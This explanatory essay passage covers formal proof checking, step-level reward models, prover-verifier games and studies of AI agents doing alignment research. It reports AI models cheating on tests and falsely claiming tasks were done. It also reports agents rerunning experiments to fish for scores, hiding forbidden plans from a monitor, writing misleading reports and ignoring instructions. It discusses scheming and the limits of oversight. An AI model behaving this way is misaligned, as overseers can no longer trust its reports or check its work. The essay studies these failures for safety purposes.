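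The kernel checks the last step of a long proof as strictly as the first, so errors do not build up as they can in a tree of AI helpers. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. In Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof reports that their own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which could process the whole proof.

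A writer can still cheat by typing "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or by declaring an unproved claim to be an axiom, meaning a starting assumption. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, which exposes both tricks. Other tricks exploit bugs in Lean or change what its symbols mean. The Lean developers' guide *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs written to deceive.

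For such proofs they recommend that someone trustworthy write the statement in a separate file. A program called comparator then processes the submitted proof in isolation, checks that it proves exactly that statement, and runs it through several independently written kernels. Using several kernels matters because Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept an invalid proof. To get past comparator, a false proof would have to exploit a flaw that all the kernels share or one in comparator itself.

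### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether the statement it has verified is the one someone meant. Course notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and make the human responsible for it.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, concerns the equation *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy this equation when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a formal version with a mistake in it:

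∀ *a b c n* ∈ ℕ, *n* ≥ 3 → *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

In words, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An agent rewarded for either proving or refuting it could earn the reward just by giving the counterexample *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3. Requiring *a* and *b* to be greater than 0 repairs the statement.

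A mistake can also make a hard statement trivially true. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose someone writes instead that for every even *n* greater than 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that if *p* and *q* are prime, then *n* = *p* + *q*. An agent can prove this similar-sounding statement by choosing 4 for both *p* and *q*. Since 4 is not prime, the condition after "if" is false, and logicians count an if-then statement with a false condition as true. Lean would accept the proof, but we would learn nothing about primes from it. The correct version requires that *p* and *q* are prime and that *n* = *p* + *q*.

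Anyone who knows Lean could catch either mistake in a minute, because each statement fits on one line. Reading one line is far easier than writing 13 million, so this is close to an ideal example of evaluation being easier than production.

But some statements are much longer. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains over a million lines of mathematics but lacks many of the definitions that advanced theorems need. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 more lines. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional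 entries on the list. The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

The theorem states that every finite simple group is on the list, so a computer-checked proof of it is also good evidence that the list defines the right groups. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and nobody would notice unless they read the definition.

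### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician can easily need longer than that to read one of the manuscripts.

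The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. A kernel catches this kind of slip, such as writing *k* − *m* for *k* + *m*, but none of the three came with Lean code, although about 45 percent of the released manuscripts did.

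Readers still have to find out what the code proves. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript gives a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI published the code it had and never suggested that it covered more, but a reader who sees that the paper comes with checked code could easily assume that Lean has checked the conjecture itself.

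By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the ones in the papers, though Xena's author saw no reason to expect mismatches. Comparing statements is much less work than following the proofs, so Lean saves people a lot of effort even when they have to make that comparison themselves.

Specialists disagree with some AI enthusiasts about how fast to write mathematics in a form that computers can check. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to do this, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The unread definitions of the sporadic groups suggest one way this could happen. Later proofs will build on today's libraries, so a wrong definition in a library could spread before anyone read it.

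### Results that their authors do not understand

STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. Its organisers wrote that AI makes it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems, the field or why anyone cared. They wanted to deal with too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers. A Lean certificate would not help with any of these, because it only shows that a result is correct.

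Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. Papers name their authors, who must all be human, and the organisers post every submission publicly. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work, mainly so the committee can tell whether the authors understand it. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

The organisers call these policies experiments. Submissions rose despite the limit of five, though there might have been more without it. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Its list for 2027 contains 1,665. The video is also an imperfect test because a model can write the script, and live questions would be harder to prepare for.

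People who ask for a proof often want to learn something from it, such as a technique that works on other problems. If nobody understands the proof, they know that the theorem is true but haven't learned what they hoped to.

### Rating every step

Most reasoning is in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. When the final answer is known, developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, but correct answers can come from bad reasoning. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. The same trick gives the wrong answer for almost every other fraction, but rewarding the correct answer here would encourage it.

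*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach, called outcome supervision, with process supervision, in which every step is rated. A model based on GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. People labelled the steps as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

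The researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions, so labeling them improved it more than labeling obvious failures would have. In a separate test, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The finished reward model gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A ten-step solution scores 82 percent if every step gets 98 percent. If one of the steps gets 20 percent instead, the score falls to 17 percent.

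To compare the two kinds of supervision, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem and selected the one that each reward model scored highest. On 500 problems not used in training, the model trained on steps selected a correct answer 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it did so 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

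On the MATH problems, the advantage of step ratings grew with the number of solutions to choose from. This is encouraging because selecting with a weak proxy often gives worse results when there are more candidates.

The two reward models had trained on different data, which makes that comparison a little unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their best reward model replaced the human labellers and everything else stayed the same. Step ratings again gave better results, with every amount of data they tried. Their explanation is that a wrong final answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, whereas a step rating shows where it is. An earlier study had found the two methods about equally good on primary-school mathematics, but Lightman and colleagues think this was because it used much less feedback.

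Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is safer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and does not treat a good outcome as proof of good behaviour. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. They used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, not to train another model. A model trained to earn high reward scores could learn to write flawed steps that still score well. The people labelling the steps were also given the correct final answers, which nobody has for an open research question.

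Human labels are expensive, so later researchers have tried to do without them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) labels steps automatically. A program can do this by continuing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. This brings back the problem with 16/64, because a bad step that leads to the right answer gets a good label. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) describes a different weakness. Step ratings generally work better for judging complete solutions, but a typical reward model may overlook where an unfinished solution is heading, and a solution can be correct at every step so far and still fail to reach the answer.

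### Writing for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on primary-school mathematics problems. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from before the training.

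The reward here measured exactly what it was supposed to measure, and no rater rewarded the wrong thing, but nothing in the reward favoured clear writing. Rewarding correctness does not always make a model's work harder to check. Wen and colleagues found that it made a model's wrong programs easier to catch.

The remedy uses a large model, the prover, and a verifier that took about a thousandth of the computing power to train. They play a game over several rounds:

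1. The verifier trains to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. A sneaky one earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so that it learns to catch the latest tricks.

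One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out that Shawna is 9 and then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age and so arrived at 75. A reader has to check the solution against the question to catch that error.

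Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people became better and faster at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that writing for a small model also helped people. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training also produces a model that is good at misleading people. The researchers suggest using that model to supply flawed examples for training critics.

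Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not get any harder to fool, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

The helpful prover, which was trained to write clear solutions, gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correct answers. This shortfall is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other model.

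They removed the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a prover trained in the ordinary game. Because the solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, a translator that made every answer convincing would be dangerous, so training penalises the translator for making a wrong answer persuasive.

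Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their models were small and old. They note that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof.

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested the same division, partly because training a model's working notes to look good might teach it to hide what it is doing. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows that this concern is reasonable. With a translator, developers don't have to train the notes to look good. But the translation may not describe how the solver reached its answer. This is fine in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, but it would matter more if an agent recommended a drug and people wanted to know its reasons.

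Both prover-verifier experiments used simple mathematics problems with known answers. Without those answers, the verifier has no labels to learn from, and nobody knows which of the sneaky prover's solutions to reward. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a habit of clear writing would carry over to questions without known answers, but they did not test this.

### What people can specify

Formal proof also applies outside mathematics, to anything that people can define precisely, such as what a chip's multiplier should output. Whether the chip will last ten years depends on its materials and how people use it, so any proof of its lifespan would apply only to a model of the chip.

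Programs are well suited to this kind of proof because their behaviour is already described in a formal language. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that the code is correct for every possible input, which no number of tests could establish.

People still have to decide what "correct" means. An obvious requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged meets it. No program can meet this requirement and also shrink every file. There are 1,024 possible files of ten bits and only 1,023 shorter ones, so at least two would have to share a compressed version, and the program could not recover both. Users want a program that shrinks the files they tend to have. Someone has to measure that on real files,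 and the kinds of files users have may change.

A city is much harder to specify. A planner could require every home to be within 500 metres of a bus stop, and a computer could prove that a map meets the requirement, even if the buses came only once a week. The planner could add rules about frequency, fares and the last bus home, but no one can prove that the list of rules is complete. People also disagree about what belongs on it and how much each item matters.

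Even if everyone agreed on the list, many of its items would depend on what people do after the system opens. A computer can prove that the new link in Braess's example slows everyone down, but the proof assumes that drivers always switch to the faster route, which a computer cannot prove about drivers in a real city.

For a novel, the main difficulty is specifying what the reader wants. A program could check that the chapters are in order and that no character is in two places at once. But even a rule that sounds safe, such as requiring dead characters to stop talking, would reject a novel like *In an Instant*, whose narrator is dead. Most readers who enjoy a book could not have described it in advance, and they enjoy it partly because it breaks a rule they would have written down.

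## Alignment research done by AI systems

Nobody can write down in advance what a good research paper or a good novel will contain. Leike and colleagues therefore imagined training an agent as an academic researcher by having people judge its papers. They assumed that reviewing a paper is much easier than writing one.

Reviewing is quicker, but it isn't very reliable. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same sample of papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. The figures are consistent because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions. Out of 100 papers, each committee accepts about 25. If they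 disagree about 25 papers, then 12 or 13 of those are ones the first committee accepted and the second rejected, which is about half of the first committee's list.

AI developers increasingly want agents to do alignment research, including the studies used to decide whether the next AI system is safe to release. Accepting a weak safety study could do more damage than accepting a weak conference paper, which does little.

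### The plan to automate alignment research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for automating alignment research as a chain. People first satisfy themselves that an initial agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Copies of that agent then help them study the next, more capable agent. If the evidence looks good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which helps study the one after that. People do a smaller share of the work at each step.

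Each step produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The chain can break if an agent sabotages the research or if nobody finds a way to align the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues set both dangers aside and argue that honest agents doing their best could still produce a convincing but wrong assessment.

The argument made by Bowkis and colleagues depends on how hard the research is to check. Some of it is easy to check, because anyone can run a program or verify a calculation, and experts agree on the result. Other tasks, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus, have no clear criteria, but people still judge them well. The difficult tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues put much of alignment research in this group, because no one can safely release a powerful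 agent to see whether it does something terrible. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how far the results apply to the agent they care about.

Scientists have often been wrong about questions like that. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They eventually abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Science can progress despite a lot of bad judgement if later experiments correct it. In alignment, the correction might come from deploying a misaligned agent.

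### Why reviewers may miss an AI system's mistakes

Human researchers make mistakes too, so the question is why an agent's would be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons.

One problem is optimisation pressure. Training a model for human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, as Wen and colleagues found for AI-written programs.

Agents also make mistakes unlike those humans make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to check. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from its style alone.

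Humans may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. A method for aligning a superintelligent system might rely on concepts people do not have, or on patterns an agent has learned from more data than anyone could read.

Finally, agents' work is likely to be more correlated than people's, because copies of one model can share blind spots, as they can in code review. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents can write papers much faster than people can read them, which leaves reviewers less time to check each paper.

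Experiments support two of these reasons, optimisation pressure and shared errors. Alien mistakes could be harder or easier to catch, since a mistake that no human would make might stand out, as the file name does once somebody looks at it. Arguments that humans cannot evaluate are still hypothetical.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are easy to catch. But the models make many of them, especially on hard tasks. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples. An agent studying alignment will also face many questions it cannot answer.

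### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Together, the papers are very strong evidence if their findings are independent, but they may all be misleading if they assume the same theory of how agents behave.

Suppose a developer initially thinks the next agent is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten papers each report one test of it. An agent that isn't scheming passes each test 90 percent of the time and a scheming agent passes 30 percent of the time, so a pass is three times as likely from an agent that isn't scheming. If the agent passes all ten tests and the tests are independent, the odds that it is not scheming are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1.

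Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent passes the tests as easily as any other agent. Because this one error could explain all ten passes, the odds against scheming are only about 10 to 1. The probability that the agent is scheming is therefore about 9 percent, rather than 1 in 59,050.

More papers of the same kind would hardly help. Even with a hundred tests that depend on the theory, the probability would still be about 9 percent. One extra test of equal quality that did not depend on the theory would lower it to about 3 percent.

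Each of the ten papers in this example could be free of errors and openly state that its theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The mistake is multiplying the results together as if those ten chances were independent.

An assessor who knew about the shared theory could correct for it, as in the calculation. But some connections may not show up when the papers are compared two at a time. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, there are three facts to record: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, yet together they determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the next agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

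A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, so that there is less to combine. This doesn't solve the problem, because the developer then has to trust the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method, doubt that existing methods of scalable oversight can deal with this. Debate and recursive reward modelling both split a hard judgement into smaller ones, but someone still has to combine the answers, and here the answers are probabilities that depend on each other in ways nobody fully knows. Some of the smaller questions are also hard. Experts would disagree, for example, about how relevant an experiment on a small model is to the next agent. Splitting is still worthwhile if the smaller questions are at least easier to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often they are.

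### Training on what people can judge

The alternative to better judging is to train an agent only on tasks that people can judge and rely on generalisation, which means that what it learns carries over to tasks they cannot judge. For example, a child who learns to add two-digit numbers can usually add five-digit ones without much further help.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. These designs are hard to grade, so developers could instead train the agent to predict how models will do on existing honesty tests, since predictions are easy to grade. To predict well, the agent might have to learn what makes models honest or dishonest, which would help it design experiments. But it might instead learn what makes models pass the tests, and if the tests don't measure honesty, the training won't teach it what makes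 models honest.

People also can't directly measure whether the skill has carried over, because they would have to judge the experiments. If they could do that reliably, they could have used those judgments to train the agent.

Testing an agent on problems that people can evaluate gives indirect evidence of how it will do on problems they cannot. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith supposes that people can evaluate physics problems at the two lowest levels of difficulty but not at the third. They can train an agent on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, that is evidence that it would also do well on level three. The evidence is weaker if something important changes between the levels, and close to worthless if the agent is deliberately manipulating its results.

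### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers at OpenAI built an experiment around the same idea. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues let a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the AI system that knows more than its supervisor. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher, and it still makes plenty of mistakes.
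2. Let the teacher label new questions, then train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, the student 75 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means training on the teacher's flawed labels worked as well as training on correct answers.

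A student model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. A large model has already learned a great deal from text, and may need the labels only to show it which question to answer. Suppose a teacher marks film reviews as positive or negative and gets 30 percent wrong at random. No simple rule predicts the mistakes, so the easiest pattern for the student to learn is the true one, and it could be right nearly every time.

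How well this worked depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier, typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80 percent by adding a training term that favored the student's own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. On chess puzzles, students recovered a fair part of the gap when the teacher was not much weaker, but almost nothing when it was very weak. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

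That last result is discouraging because predicting people's preferences is what a reward model does and is the closest of the three to what alignment requires.

The main objection to the experiment is that a weak model's errors may not be like a person's. Suppose a human reviewer also gets 30 percent of cases wrong, but does so by approving every report with a long list of references. A capable student could easily learn that rule. It would then reproduce the reviewer's mistakes and score 70 percent, having recovered none of the gap. Burns and colleagues note that future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a human would say, including when the human is wrong. A small model's errors might be harder to imitate, which would make the experimental results too encouraging.

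Some evidence suggests that the kind of error matters. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that student models gained more when their knowledge differed from their teachers'. Since more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, a chain in which each model teaches a slightly better one may lose some of this benefit.

In 2026, Anthropic assigned nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to improve weak-to-strong training. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results. Researchers gave each agent a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point so that they would not all try the same thing (Anthropic, *Automated alignment researchers*). Two human researchers had spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work, and had recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher's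 score and the ceiling. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, according to Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the ceiling were 80, the humans' result would correspond to a student that scores 64.6 percent, and the agents' result to one that scores 79.4. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour.

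Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research "is already practical", but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried to use the result in production. The agents could send each attempt to a server and get back a score, so they were searching for whatever worked in that one setting. A person who improved a method by trial and error against the same server might also have seen the gains vanish in production.

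### Ten failures with a score

A later study from the Anthropic Fellows Program paid more attention to whether its results would generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, made-up facts and reward hacking. For each problem, the study used a small open model that had it and three to five ways of measuring it with public benchmarks.

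Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, write a short paper describing its method, train the small model for about half an hour, and receive a score. It could also see what the other four had tried. A second copy of Claude read the code before each run to check that the agent was not training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.

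A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's honest answers from 60 to 80 percent would score 50 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that scored 90 percent on two benchmarks and zero on a third would therefore score zero overall, although its arithmetic mean would be 60 percent. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of a single benchmark. When the researchers let agents optimise only one benchmark, the results did not carry over.

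Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the distance. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers had another AI system talk with the trained models in invented situations and try to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

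For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to how well they did.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The people never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The comparison is more informative about cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so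 a developer can afford to have agents try many ideas and let people refine the good ones.

All ten winning methods also made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, which a user would probably notice. A method was disqualified only if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

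The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor, which was another copy of Claude, flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, though none of the flagged methods was among the winners. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The count includes only the attempts that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more.

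They also tried something closer to Bowkis and colleagues' plan, in which a model helps to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using around 2,400 training examples, it brought the early model's score on simulated conversations to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is impressive, but weaker evidence than the main results, because the agent was optimising directly for the score on those conversations, which the main study had used as an independent test.

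Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures, meaning ones that people already know how to measure. If a failure is too new to have a benchmark, an agent has nothing to optimise. They also did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they contrast their study, in which they used an objective benchmark to judge what worked, with research that is hard to supervise.

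People made the hard judgement beforehand, when they decided whether a benchmark of deception really measures deception. The researchers read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. Claude models did the research, checked the code, held the test conversations and marked them. If these models share a mistaken idea of what honesty looks like, they could miss the same problem at every stage.

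### Research questions without a score

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of AI models, extra computing power for experiments and internet access. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any submission.

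Both rejected it without hesitation. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents did all of the engineering unaided and started from ideas much like those of the human researchers. But they tested those ideas on small datasets that they assembled by hand or generated, and when they found nothing, they presented the null result as a finding. Both agents gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the paper's length limit.

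The agents had asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

This somewhat supports the assumption that reviewing is easier than writing, since the AI reviewers could see faults that the agents could not repair. The support is limited because the papers' faults were easy to see, and the human reviewers had spent months on the same questions, far more preparation than reviewers normally have. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers and might have favoured their own approach. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of the same problems.

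Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave agents a task that had a score but still required a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. The model seems to have copied older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

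When Fable 5 and Sol got stuck, they repeatedly ran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, a practice that accounted for most of the cheating in Anthropic's study. Fable 5 noted in its working that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention them at all. In their reports, both models explained in detail how the new technique worked, but did not make clear that it did very little and barely acknowledged the earlier work it came from.

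Owen and Bye point out that the reports were not directly untrue. A reviewer who checked every sentence might have found nothing false, and would still have come away believing that the technique worked. Epoch's researchers discovered that the reports were misleading because they had the transcripts and the time to read them. If people have to do this for every paper an agent writes, they lose much of the benefit of having the agent write it.

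Newer models did somewhat better, but the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with an uncredited partial version of the published method. Owen and Bye expect this to change as models improve, and say that the models they tested did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Auditing what researchers understand

If nobody can check all of an agent's work, someone can at least check that the people responsible for the agent know what it does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, proposes that AI developers do this routinely. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people in charge of it. The audit would resemble an oral exam for a doctorate, and the researchers would not be allowed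 to use AI to answer.

Researchers would need to thoroughly understand the design of the work and what the code does, and to know the results and their analysis well. Together they would have to cover everything important, though no one person would have to know it all. If they failed, work on that contribution and any release that depended on it would stop until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the team would lose its permission to release anything and could have to withdraw earlier releases.

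The proposal responds to a change in how AI companies work. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. A person can approve a result without understanding it. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

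Auditors would examine only a sample, which is enough to find widespread problems. If a team doesn't understand 20 percent of its contributions, ten random audits have an 89 percent chance of catching at least one of them. If it doesn't understand 1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent. Auditors could therefore miss a single badly understood experiment, although choosing the most important work to audit would improve the odds. The possibility of an audit could also make people more careful. In a 1996 experiment, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more thoroughly.

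A research team can understand its work very well and still be wrong, as the physicists who believed in the aether were. The audits also would not require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, although this is where alignment researchers most need to know more. The exemption is sensible, since nobody in the industry can yet explain this reliably and every team would otherwise fail. But it means that a team could pass an audit of its safety assessment without knowing whether the model is scheming. The audits would be better at catching the problem that Epoch found, since anyone who properly understood those experiments would know that the reruns had produced the gains.

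### Whether the problem is manageable

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues about evaluating alignment research, and argues that the difficulty depends on the type of research. Some of it aims to raise a number, such as an honesty score. Some resembles ordinary science, where researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed and what else could explain the result. The rest is conceptual, such as working out what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet, and can only be evaluated by thinking and arguing.

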